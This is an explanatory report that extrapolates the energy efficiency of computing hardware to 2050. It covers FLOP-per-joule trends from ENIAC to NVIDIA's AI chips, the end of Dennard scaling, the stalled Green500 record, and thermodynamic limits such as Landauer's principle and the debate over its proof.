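# Extrapolating hardware efficiency trends to 2050 and where physical limits would bind

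## Computation per joule and what could limit it

The energy efficiency of computing is the amount of computation a machine performs per joule of energy. It has grown exponentially since the electronic computers of the 1940s, doubling every one and a half to three years. Nearly all digital chips now use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) transistors, and these chips turn practically all the electricity they draw into heat. The physical minimum for heat per operation is probably about a hundredth of present levels for CMOS chips, and is roughly a millionth for any machine that erases information as it computes. How much computation a given supply of electricity can support in 2050 will depend on where in that range progress stops.

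### The unit of measurement

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and its power in joules per second (watts). Dividing speed by power cancels the seconds and gives operations per joule (FLOP/J), which is the same as FLOP/s per watt.

The H100, NVIDIA's processor for AI work (NVIDIA, 2022), has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and a rated power of 700 W. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) divide the speed by the power to get 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule (FLOP/J), or 0.7 picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² J) per operation.

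The H100's efficiency varies greatly with precision, the number of bits that hold each number, which engineers include in the unit (FP64, FP16, FP8 or FP4). The same is true of a site built around Rubin, the GPU that NVIDIA now has in full production. NVIDIA quotes the output of such a site for 40,000 GPUs on 100 MW.

| Hardware and power | Precision | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | FP64 | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ |
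| H100, 700 W | FP16 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| H100, 700 W | FP8 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Rubin site, 100 MW | FP16 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Rubin site, 100 MW | FP8 | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| Rubin site, 100 MW | FP4 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

At FP16, the Rubin site is barely more efficient than a single H100, partly because its 100 MW supplies the whole site and not just the GPUs. At FP4, its efficiency is ten times the H100's FP16 figure. Anyone comparing two efficiency figures therefore has to check the precision and what the power figure covers. NVIDIA's H100 specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second, double the figure above, because it includes multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. The table excludes them.

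Using fewer bits per number saves energy. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its bits, and the energy needed to multiply two numbers by the schoolbook method is proportional to the square of the bits. Ho and colleagues use the square to convert their results between precisions, so going from 16 bits to 4 improves energy efficiency by a factor of 16 in the ideal case. Real chips have gained less. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, halving the precision roughly doubles throughput. Further gains from this source are also close to exhausted, because common AI formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room below that.

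For an exponential trend, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate. Epoch AI describes leading chips as gaining roughly 40% in efficiency a year and also as doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since efficiency growing 40% a year would double every 2.1 years, and the 2.7-year doubling time implies growth of only 29% a year. Over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, efficiency would increase by a factor of about 3,200 at the higher rate and about 470 at the lower one.

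### How a CMOS gate turns energy into heat

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that computes a simple function, such as whether two inputs are both 1. Its output wire is at the supply voltage V to represent a 1 and at zero volts to represent a 0. The wire and the transistors it feeds act as a capacitor, so raising the wire's voltage requires adding charge. The capacitance C is the amount of charge needed per volt.

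When the output goes from 0 to 1, the power supply delivers an energy of CV². Half of this is stored on the wire, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor that carried the current. When the output returns to 0, another transistor drains the charge to ground, and the stored half becomes heat as well. Each change of state therefore dissipates ½CV², and a full round trip dissipates CV². Published figures use either value, but the difference rarely matters for order-of-magnitude estimates. The loss occurs because the circuit turns the stored energy into heat instead of recovering it for the next operation.

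According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), earlier kinds of gate drew power even when they weren't computing anything. A CMOS gate draws power only while its output is changing, which is about 1% of the time even in a busy machine. The switch to CMOS in the 1980s cut the power for a given computation more than thirtyfold.

Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64 × 10⁻¹⁸ F) for a state-of-the-art transistor. At 0.7 V that makes CV² about 31 attojoules (3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ J), and with some allowance for stray capacitance they put the range at 30 to 50 attojoules. One multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone.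 This is thousands of times more because the step takes thousands of switching events, and the wires between the transistors have to charge and discharge too.

Lowering either voltage or capacitance reduces the energy used, but lowering voltage helps more because energy depends on its square. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, notes that running at 0.5 V takes half the energy of 0.7 V and a quarter of the energy of 1 V. He says that below about 0.5 V, circuits become too slow to justify the energy saved. Capacitance depends mostly on how far signals travel. Dally estimates that adding one bit takes about as much energy as sending it 10 micrometres along a wire, and a chip may be nearly 3 centimetres across.

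### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades the industry reduced capacitance and voltage together. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of reducing every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, κ. Capacitance falls by κ because the wires are shorter, and V² falls by κ², so the energy per switch falls by κ³. With the usual κ of 1.4 per generation, that is a factor of 2.7.

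The gates also switch κ times faster, and κ² times as many fit on the same area. The three effects (1/κ³ for energy, κ for speed, κ² for number) cancel exactly, so the power per square millimetre stays constant. Each generation offered twice the transistors at a higher clock speed for the same heat. In practice, chips got hotter through the 1990s because designers raised clock speeds faster than the rule allowed, but the scaling kept the heat manageable.

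The trend broke down because of the voltage. A transistor switches current off by raising an energy barrier in the electrons' path, but heat spreads out the electrons' energies. The scale of that spread is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K. Dividing by the charge of one electron gives the equivalent voltage, about 26 millivolts. This voltage depends only on temperature, so miniaturisation does not change it. Some electrons always have enough energy to cross the barrier, and the current they make is called leakage. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on.

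Early threshold voltages were near 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, so the industry could lower them for years without a noticeable effect on power. But lowering the threshold by 500 millivolts increases leakage a hundred-thousandfold. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, leakage had become a noticeable part of total power, and thresholds nearly stopped falling. The supply voltage had to stop falling too, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between its supply and threshold voltages. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) dates the breakdown of this scaling to around 2005 and connects it with the "power wall" that halted the rise of clock frequencies.

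With voltage fixed, energy per switch falls by a factor of only κ, or 1.4, in each generation instead of 2.7. Power density doubles rather than staying constant, because a circuit shrunk to half its area and run at the higher speed its transistors allow gives off as much heat as before.

Efficiency nevertheless kept improving after 2005. Capacitance continued to fall, as Mamaluy and colleagues note, and designers found other large energy savings, including lower numerical precision and less overhead per operation. In Dally's example of overhead, a general-purpose processor uses 250 pJ to carry out an instruction for a 16-bit addition, though the addition itself needs only 0.032 pJ. An AI chip spreads the energy of one instruction over a whole block of matrix arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to 22% of the energy of the arithmetic itself. That gain can't be repeated, because removing the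 remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the total energy. Part of the recent trend thus comes from sources that are running out, which is a reason for caution in extrapolating it to 2050.

### Three kinds of limit

The most basic limit is thermodynamic. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information releases, on average, at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K, whatever the machine is made of. The resulting cap on computation per joule depends on how many bits each operation erases. An H100 uses 0.7 pJ for an FP16 operation, enough to erase some 250 million bits at the Landauer bound. If the operation needs to erase a few hundred bits, the H100 uses about a million times the minimum energy. A reversible computer erases no bits, so this minimum does not apply to it.

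Conventional chips will reach an engineering limit long before the Landauer bound. Their transistors must switch reliably despite thermal noise, which Mamaluy and colleagues estimate requires at least about 100 kT per switching event, over a hundred times the Landauer bound. Each operation needs many switching events, and each event charges a length of wire at a voltage that can't be lowered much because of leakage. Adding up these energies at their lowest plausible values gives a CMOS ceiling, the highest computation per joule that chips of the present kind could reach. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of this ceiling is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. Unlike the Landauer bound, the CMOS ceiling rests on judgements about how small, how sparse and how low in voltage real circuits can become. It doesn't apply to designs that break its assumptions, such as analog chips or chips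 that recover the energy stored on their wires.

Heat removal limits how much computation fits into a given area or volume, rather than computation per joule. If the H100's 700 W all came from its 814 mm² of silicon, the heat flux would be 86 watts per square centimetre. The maximum rate of computation per square centimetre equals the heat flux that the cooling system can remove multiplied by the computation per joule. A designer who reaches the cooling limit can spread the same work over more silicon or run it at a slower clock without necessarily increasing the energy per operation. That energy may rise somewhat in practice, because spreading the work out lengthens the wires and hot transistors leak more current.

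NVIDIA now sells an air-cooled version of the H100 rated at 350 to 400 W, well above the 130 W that the National Research Council in 2011 called the physical limit for cooling a processor with air. But *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a design study for data centres in space, describes the newest 3 nm and 2 nm processors as apparently near a thermal limit, and suggests that smaller generations will have to stay below about 80 °C to deliver any gain in computation per watt.

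### From efficiency to total computation

Forecasters care about computation per joule because of an identity:

total computation = power × computation per joule × time

The Rubin site in the table would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations if it ran for 90 days at its peak FP8 rate (10⁸ W × 7 × 10¹² FLOP/J × 7.8 × 10⁶ s). Real workloads reach only part of that peak, so they perform fewer than 7 × 10¹² operations per joule.

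Gains in power and efficiency multiply, so a thousandfold increase in computation from runs of the same length could come from roughly thirtyfold more power and thirtyfold better efficiency. If efficiency has stopped improving, power would have to grow a thousandfold. Power use is already rising because, according to Epoch AI, companies are installing chips faster than each generation improves on the last.

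As long as electricity prices stay at their current level, a limit on computation per joule also limits computation per dollar. This limit matters little today because electricity costs much less than the hardware. Ho and colleagues compare the $30,000 price of an H100 in 2023 with about $3,000 for five years of its electricity. But if manufacturing becomes much cheaper and efficiency does not keep pace, electricity will become the main cost, and further savings in manufacturing will do little to make computation cheaper.

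If efficiency grew at either of Epoch AI's two rates, it would reach several hundred to a few thousand times its present level by 2050. That is above the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling but far below the Landauer bound. The trend can therefore continue to 2050 only if conventional chips don't reach their ceiling before then, or if another kind of computer is ready to take over when they do.

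## Measured trends in hardware efficiency since 1946

### Koomey's law

The longest record of computing efficiency begins with ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US War Department announced in February 1946. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Koomey, Berard and colleagues fitted an exponential to data on machines from ENIAC to the PCs and servers of 2009. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. At that rate, efficiency doubled about 40 times in 63 years, which is roughly a trillionfold increase.

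Koomey and his colleagues divided the number of computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. The power figures are measurements. Most of the performance figures come from a 2007 history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus, who put machines as different as ENIAC and a modern PC on a common scale. A "computation" is therefore a unit of general computing work, not a FLOP at any fixed precision, so Koomey's figures don't convert directly into FLOP/J.

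The rate of improvement varied less than one might expect as technology changed. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years from 1946 to 1958, when most computers used vacuum tubes. Designers had reason to cut power because heat made tubes unreliable, and the smaller tubes and lower currents that made machines faster also saved energy. Efficiency improved even faster during the switch to transistors, then more slowly while engineers were wiring transistors together one by one. PC efficiency doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009.

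The efficiency trend continued through the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors, which gives some support to the idea that it could continue if a new kind of computer replaced CMOS. But that is the only switch of its size in the record, and efficiency varied widely during it. Between 1959 and 1961, the most and least efficient computers on the market differed by about a factor of 100.

Koomey and colleagues expected efficiency to keep doubling about every year and a half, and thought it could improve faster if the industry made that a priority. They based this on how much room for improvement remained. In 1985, the physicist Richard Feynman had estimated that computers using electrons for switching could in theory become 10¹¹ times more efficient than the machines of his day. By 2009, efficiency had improved by a factor of only about 4 × 10⁴.

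### The slowdown after 2000

The forecast was wrong, and the slowdown had begun before it was published. Later re-analyses found that after 2000, efficiency doubled about every 2.6 to 2.7 years, growing around 30% a year instead of 56%. The timing fits the end of Dennard scaling, when supply voltages stopped falling.

A slowdown of this size is easy to miss in a regression over many decades, because a straight line on a logarithmic chart fits the data well with or without it. From 2000 to 2009, efficiency would have risen 53-fold with a doubling time of 1.57 years but only 11-fold with a doubling time of 2.6 years, a fivefold difference. In Koomey's data, computers from the same year differ by a factor of two or three, partly because the sample mixes laptops, desktops, servers and supercomputers, and efficiency varies by twelve orders of magnitude over the full period.

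Efficiency in typical use also matters, because servers in ordinary businesses run near full load only 5 to 15% of the time, and desktops even less. Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, describes work with Samuel Naffziger of AMD on this measure, which includes the energy that devices use while idling, on standby and asleep. Between 2008 and 2016, efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency. This trend benefits battery-powered laptops but has little bearing on AI training, which keeps chips busy for weeks at a time.

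Servers have become faster partly by using more power, so their speed has increased more than their efficiency. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (2024) analyses results from a benchmark that measures the power use of x86 servers, the standard business type, at several levels of load. At full load, average power per processor socket rose from 119 W in tests up to 2010 to 303 W in tests since 2022. Work done per joule still improved over the same years.

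The newest re-analysis, *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024), finds that the maximum energy efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, a growth rate of 35% a year. The sample was 9,682 computers from thirty editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest machines, according to a press release on the study (AlphaGalileo, *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles every 27 months*). Performance doubled faster, every 1.85 years. If both rates describe the same machines, their power consumption doubled about once a decade.

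This series has an advantage over Koomey's because the TOP500 ranks every machine on the same FP64 benchmark, so none of the 35% comes from using fewer bits per number. Some of it comes from supercomputing's move to GPUs in those years.

### AI chips

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 AI accelerators. The performance and power figures come mainly from manufacturers' datasheets, so trends based on them describe peak performance.

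Epoch AI has published two conflicting rates of efficiency improvement for leading chips. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of two years, which agree with each other. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with material from 2026, repeats the 40%. The November 2026 overview gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which matches neither page and is probably a mistaken description of the historical fit.

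Growth of 29% a year may describe recent progress better than 40%. According to Epoch AI's overview, the B200 of 2024, one of NVIDIA's main AI chips, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, another of its main AI chips. Tripling in four years is growth of 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. The gain would have been 2.8-fold at 29% a year and 3.8-fold at 40%. The overview also reports that computation per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years and that efficiency improves at roughly the same rate.

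Two chips are weak evidence, and the result depends on which chips count as leading. In October 2024, Meta's in-house MTIA was the most efficient accelerator at FP16, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J. That was about 1.5 times the efficiency of the H100, which was far more widely used.

Measurements of whole systems are less sensitive to the choice of chip. In 2025 Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019 and found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year while their power doubled each year. Epoch estimated that their efficiency grew 1.34× a year, doubling every 2.4 years. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in power gives 1.25× a year, a doubling every 3.1 years. These two estimates from the same dataset differ by almost as much as the rates in Epoch's overview.

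| Hardware | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vacuum-tube computers | 1946–1958 | 67% | 1.35 |
| Computers of all kinds | 1946–2009 | 56% | 1.57 |
| PCs | 1975–2009 | 58% | 1.52 |
| Computers of all kinds | after 2000 | 29–31% | 2.6–2.7 |
| Most efficient supercomputers, FP64 | 2008–2023 | 35% | 2.3 |
| Leading AI chips, long-run fit | to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 |
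| AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 |
| NVIDIA A100 to B200 | 2020–2024 | 32% | 2.5 |

The long-run fit for AI chips is the highest of the figures since 2000. A range of 30 to 35% a year is a better estimate of the current rate than 40%, because the comparison of recent chips and the study of whole systems both fall in that range. Supercomputers also improved at about that rate up to 2023.

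### The stalled record at double precision

Supercomputers have since stopped improving on the measure used by the Green500, which re-ranks the machines in the TOP500 by operations per joule. Each machine runs High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a large system of linear equations in double precision (FP64).

In November 2024 the German development system JEDI led the Green500 ranking at 72.73 billion FLOP/s per watt, or 7.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J (TOP500, 2025). The French system KAIROS took first place a year later at 73.28 billion (TOP500, 2025) and still held it in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). The top ten was the same in November 2026 as in June, according to Günsch's article *Green500* on the German technology site ComputerBase. The record therefore rose by less than 1% in two years. At the rate that Prieto and colleagues measured, it would have reached about 133 billion.

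The main reason is that the leading machines all use old chips. JEDI and KAIROS both use NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. According to Günsch, five of the current top ten machines use the GH200, three use the H100, and two use AMD's MI300A. None uses Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200, although it has been out since 2024.

Better engineering around those chips would also gain little efficiency. An H100 has a rated FP64 efficiency of 9.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J. KAIROS reaches about three-quarters of that on a real program, counting the energy used by its CPUs and network. Running the chips more slowly might save some energy, but a large improvement would need a chip with more efficient FP64 circuits.

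Chip designers have had little reason to improve 64-bit (FP64) arithmetic. Every chip has limited area and power, and a circuit that multiplies 64-bit numbers uses far more of both than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers. Customers for AI chips want narrow formats such as FP8 and FP4, so designers devote the area and power to those. A new generation of chips can be several times better at these formats and no better at FP64.

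The same supercomputer can run much faster at lower precision. The HPL-MxP benchmark solves the same kind of equations as standard HPL, but does most of the arithmetic at lower precision and then refines the answer. In June 2026, TOP500 reported that El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on standard HPL, and Aurora 11.5 times as fast. The largest ratio was 24.4, for SoftBank's CHIE-4, which suggests that its chips have comparatively little hardware for double precision. If a machine draws similar power in both tests, its efficiency rises by about the same factor as its speed, even though its transistors haven't changed.

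The Green500 is an imperfect measure of progress, partly because small systems tend to score higher. ROMEO-2025 has the same architecture as KAIROS but is several times larger, and its efficiency is 3% lower, at 70.91 billion FLOP/s per watt. That difference is larger than the record's entire improvement since 2024. The ranking also depends on people building new supercomputers and submitting results, and TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in the November 2026 list, by far the fewest ever. The flat record is good evidence that FP64 efficiency has had little commercial attention, but it does little to show that efficiency has reached a physical limit.

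### Where the gains in AI chips came from

AI chips have improved through better transistors, specialised circuits and lower precision. The best known of these circuits is the tensor core, which multiplies and adds whole blocks of numbers with one instruction.

Total machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that raw operations per second have grown about 20% a year, before counting gains from tensor cores and narrower number formats. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, by Rahman, gives a higher rate of 36% for 16-bit arithmetic alone, also before counting tensor cores and AI number formats. On a logarithmic scale, where successive improvements add up, raw gains make up two-fifths of the total if their rate is 20% and two-thirds if it is 36%. Specialised circuits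 and lower precision supplied the rest. This split is only approximate because the three rates cover different chips and periods.

Even the raw gains aren't all due to better transistors. Rahman credits rising transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements, but also designs tailored to AI. The gains are also measured per chip, so they partly reflect higher power. An H100 is rated at 700 W, and a typical AI chip now draws around 1,000 W. Better transistors must therefore have increased computation per joule by less than raw speed has grown.

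Supercomputer results suggest how the gains from lower precision and specialised circuits compare. LineShine, the Chinese machine that currently leads the TOP500, ran only 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on standard HPL, which TOP500 attributes to the machine's CPU-only design. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles throughput, so going from 64 bits to 16 should give a factor of four, close to what LineShine achieved. The GPU machines with ratios of 8 to 12 gained two to three times as much, probably because of their matrix circuits. The comparison is rough because the machines may not all have used the same number formats.

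The rule also gives the approximate size of the precision effect in AI. Going from 32 bits to 8 takes two halvings and going to 4 takes three, so AI chips have gained a factor of four to eight in throughput this way, or 15 to 23% a year over ten years. Only some published comparisons include this gain. The threefold improvement from the A100 to the B200 matches the two chips' ratings at FP16, so it excludes the gain from lower precision. A user who also moved from FP16 to FP4 would gain roughly another factor of four, making the improvement twelvefold, or 86% a year. A forecaster who took that for the underlying trend would be badly misled, because the user can't repeat the switch to FP4.

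Even if AI models could work with formats below 4 bits, going from 4 bits to 1 would allow only two more halvings, for another factor of four. Instruction overhead is also already low, so more of any further improvement will have to come from transistors and wiring. If raw speed per chip kept growing at 20% a year and nothing else improved, performance would double only every 3.8 years. Efficiency would double even more slowly if power per chip kept rising.

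### Whether a trend can reveal its own ceiling

An exponential curve has no ceiling in it, so fitting one to past data can't produce an estimate of where progress stops. Fitting a curve that levels off is an obvious alternative. The usual choice is the logistic curve, on which efficiency E grows at a rate

growth rate = g × (1 − E/C)

where C is the ceiling and g is the growth rate far below it. The trouble is that the ceiling has almost no effect until E gets close to it. Suppose g is 35% a year and C is 200 times the efficiency of the H100, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for CMOS. At the H100's level, the ceiling would have slowed growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, growth would still be 31.5% a year. Current estimates of the growth rate range from 25 to 40%, so nobody could pick out a slowdown that small.

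Real limits can also slow efficiency gains more abruptly than a logistic curve would suggest. Someone looking at a chart of efficiency up to 2000 would have seen no sign that Dennard scaling was about to end.

A slowdown doesn't prove that a limit is near. Koomey's law slowed after 2000 because one source of improvement had run out, but efficiency kept doubling every two to three years from other sources. The Green500 record, which is measured at FP64, has stalled while the industry makes large gains at FP4.

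Measured efficiency sets a lower bound on the physical limit, since existing chips can't exceed that limit. Any estimate of the limit for FP16 has to be above the 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J that Meta's MTIA offers. Trends at a fixed precision are also more informative than trends that mix formats, because they exclude the gains from lowering precision, which have a known limit. But the physical limit depends on how much energy a transistor needs to switch reliably and how much heat erasing a bit must release, and a regression on past machines contains no information about either.

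## Theory: the least heat a computation must produce

The second law of thermodynamics sets the least heat a machine must release when it erases a bit, so physicists can calculate this minimum without data on any real machine. The minimum caps the number of erasures per joule. To calculate a cap on operations per joule, physicists must also assume how many bits each operation erases and how reliable and fast the machine must be. Reasonable assumptions differ enough to change the cap by a factor of several thousand.

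### The bound for a single bit

Entropy measures how many states a physical system might be in. If there are W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A memory cell equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before. The cell then has only one possible state and an entropy of k ln 1, which is zero, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2.

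According to the second law, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K the right-hand side is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J, and one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

This is because the microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. If a memory cell ends up at 0 from either starting value, the difference between the two cases must remain somewhere else, in practice in the motion of molecules that the heat has disturbed.

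A thought experiment proposed by the physicist Leo Szilard in 1929 shows where the energy goes. A cylinder holds a single gas molecule, and a partition traps it in the left half (0) or the right half (1). To erase the bit, an experimenter removes the partition and slowly pushes in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The average pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V, so halving the volume takes work of kT ln 2. The molecule's energy doesn't change because its temperature stays constant, so all of the work leaves the cylinder as heat.

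Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) put the minimum heat at around kT for each irreversible function. The exact minimum is kT ln 2 for erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) derives how an ideal device would divide the heat between 0s and 1s when the odds are uneven. If 90% of the bits it erases are 0s, the ideal device releases 0.11 kT for each 0 and 2.3 kT for each 1. The average is 0.33 kT, less than half of kT ln 2, but a designer can reach it only by knowing the odds in advance and building the device to suit them.

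### Bennett's escape route

The bound applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because its input can always be worked out from its output, but an AND gate loses some, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Landauer thought that most real computation would unavoidably consist of irreversible steps like the AND gate, so the minimum heat would grow with the length of the computation.

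Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) showed that a computation can avoid erasing information. His machine records every step, which makes each step reversible but fills the memory. Because the computation determines every entry in the record, the machine can copy out its answer and then run backwards, undoing the entries one by one until only the answer and the original input remain. Erasing a random record of the same length would produce as much heat as the machine had saved.

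Condon and colleagues explain that Bennett's original method for reversible computation needs memory in proportion to the number of steps, even for a calculation that would otherwise use very little. Later methods use less memory but take more time. Nobody has shown that every computation can run reversibly with only a constant-factor increase in both memory and time.

Overwriting the leftover input with the next problem's input also erases information, so the machine must release heat. The minimum heat a reversible computer must release therefore depends on the size of the problems it discards, not on the number of steps it takes to solve them. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but nearly all deployed computers are irreversible.

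### The dispute over the proof

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but a minority of philosophers and engineers deny that anyone has proved it. The best-known critic is John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he makes two main objections.

Thermal fluctuations can push a process at the scale of single molecules backwards as well as forwards. The odds that the process has finished, rather than returned to its starting point, are e^(ΔS/k) to one, where ΔS is the total entropy it creates. An erasure that created only k ln 2 would have odds of two to one. Odds of 20 to one require 3k, more than four times as much entropy. Norton concludes that no real erasure can get near the Landauer bound, and that proofs which treat fluctuations as a minor disturbance leave out the main source of entropy.

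He also objects to counting ignorance as entropy. The usual derivation gives the cell an entropy of k ln 2 because its value is unknown, but a trapped molecule is on one side whether or not anyone knows which. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) applies a similar argument to working computers. Their designers work hard to keep each bit at a definite value, so on this view a bit has zero entropy before and after erasure, and the bound doesn't follow.

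Norton still derives a minimum of k ln 2, with a different argument, for erasures that use the same procedure for either value and leave the surroundings in the same state either way. If the surroundings may keep a trace of the old value, he finds no minimum. His example is turning the cylinder 90 degrees, so that the difference between left and right becomes one between up and down. This moves the bit without destroying it, so a computer that did it repeatedly would run out of places to put old bits.

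The fullest reply is a proof by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, works with average heat over many runs, so fluctuations of any size are already included. For a procedure that resets a bit from either value, he shows that

e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1

where δ₀ and δ₁ are the average entropy created when the bit starts as 0 and as 1. No probability for the bit's value appears in the inequality. A designer can make 0s cheap to erase, but only by making 1s expensive. The device tuned for 90% zeros sits exactly at the limit, with δ₀ = 0.11k and δ₁ = 2.3k, and the plain average of the two can never be below k ln 2. This also answers the point about definite values, because one device has to cope with both.

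The remaining disagreement is largely about what to count. Myrvold treats the fields and partitions that act on the bit as outside controls and leaves out the dissipation from moving them. Norton counts the whole system, including this machinery. Myrvold accepts that if every real process were as far from reversible as Norton believes, the theorem would not require irreversible logic to produce extra heat. But he argues that a slow enough process can come arbitrarily close to reversible on average. Experiments have brought slow erasures close to kT ln 2, but they measure heat at the bit and not in the apparatus, so they don't settle this point.

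The outcome hardly matters for conventional chips. If fluctuations make erasure take more energy than Landauer thought, the maximum computation per joule is lower, but the Landauer bound is still a safe upper limit. The outcome matters more for reversible computers. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, lists among the main objections the claim that all data processing dissipates at least kT ln 2, whether or not it is logically reversible. If that were true, Bennett's reversible approach could not get below that limit.

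### Why cooling does not help

The bound is proportional to temperature, which suggests running computers cold. At 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit need only release 3.8 × 10⁻²³ J, or 75 times less than at 300 K. But something has to carry that heat from the cold computer to its warm surroundings. The French engineer Sadi Carnot found the limit on how well any heat engine or refrigerator can work. To move heat Q from a temperature T_c up to T_h, a refrigerator needs work of at least Q(T_h/T_c − 1). Adding the computer's own energy Q gives

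total energy ≥ Q × T_h/T_c = kT_c ln 2 × T_h/T_c = kT_h ln 2

Including refrigeration, a computer at 4 K in a room at 300 K uses at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per erased bit, the same minimum as a computer running at 300 K. Real refrigerators need considerably more energy than Carnot's minimum.

Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer bound, so cooling them could still save energy overall, for example by reducing leakage and allowing lower voltages. At 4 K, though, the electronics would have to use less than a 75th of their normal energy for cooling to save any, even with a perfect refrigerator.

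The bound depends on the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. A computer in space could radiate its heat at 100 K, which would cut the bound to a third of its value at 300 K. But the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so the radiator would need 81 times the area of one at 300 K to shed the same amount of heat.

### The cost of reliability

A stored bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or thermal motion will flip it. In *Metastable Dynamical Computing with Energy Landscapes*, Pratt, Ray and Crutchfield (2026) model the bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill. The chance that a fluctuation carries the particle over a hill of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT).

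Suppose, for example, that each bit has 10¹² chances a second to cross its barrier and that a chip holds 10¹¹ bits. With a barrier of 40 kT, the chance of crossing per attempt is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A single bit would then flip about once in three days, and the chip would suffer about 400,000 errors a second. Limiting the chip to one error a year takes a barrier of 70 kT, or about 100 times the Landauer bound. The exact assumptions make little difference because the error rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height, dropping tenfold for every 2.3 kT added.

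That fits the range given by Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he describes a thermal limit of 40 to 100 kT per operation, depending on how reliable the machine has to be.

A high barrier doesn't in itself force a machine to release that much heat. Pratt and colleagues compare two ways to set a bit to 1. In the efficient method, the controller lowers the barrier until the two valleys merge, tilts the landscape towards the 1 side, raises the barrier again and then removes the tilt. If each step is slow enough, the particle stays near the bottom of a valley and the heat approaches kT ln 2. In the other method, the controller tilts the landscape while there are still two valleys, until the valley on the 0 side disappears. A particle there drops into the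 other valley and releases the energy of the fall as heat. Going slower doesn't reduce this heat, because the particle still drops when the valley disappears.

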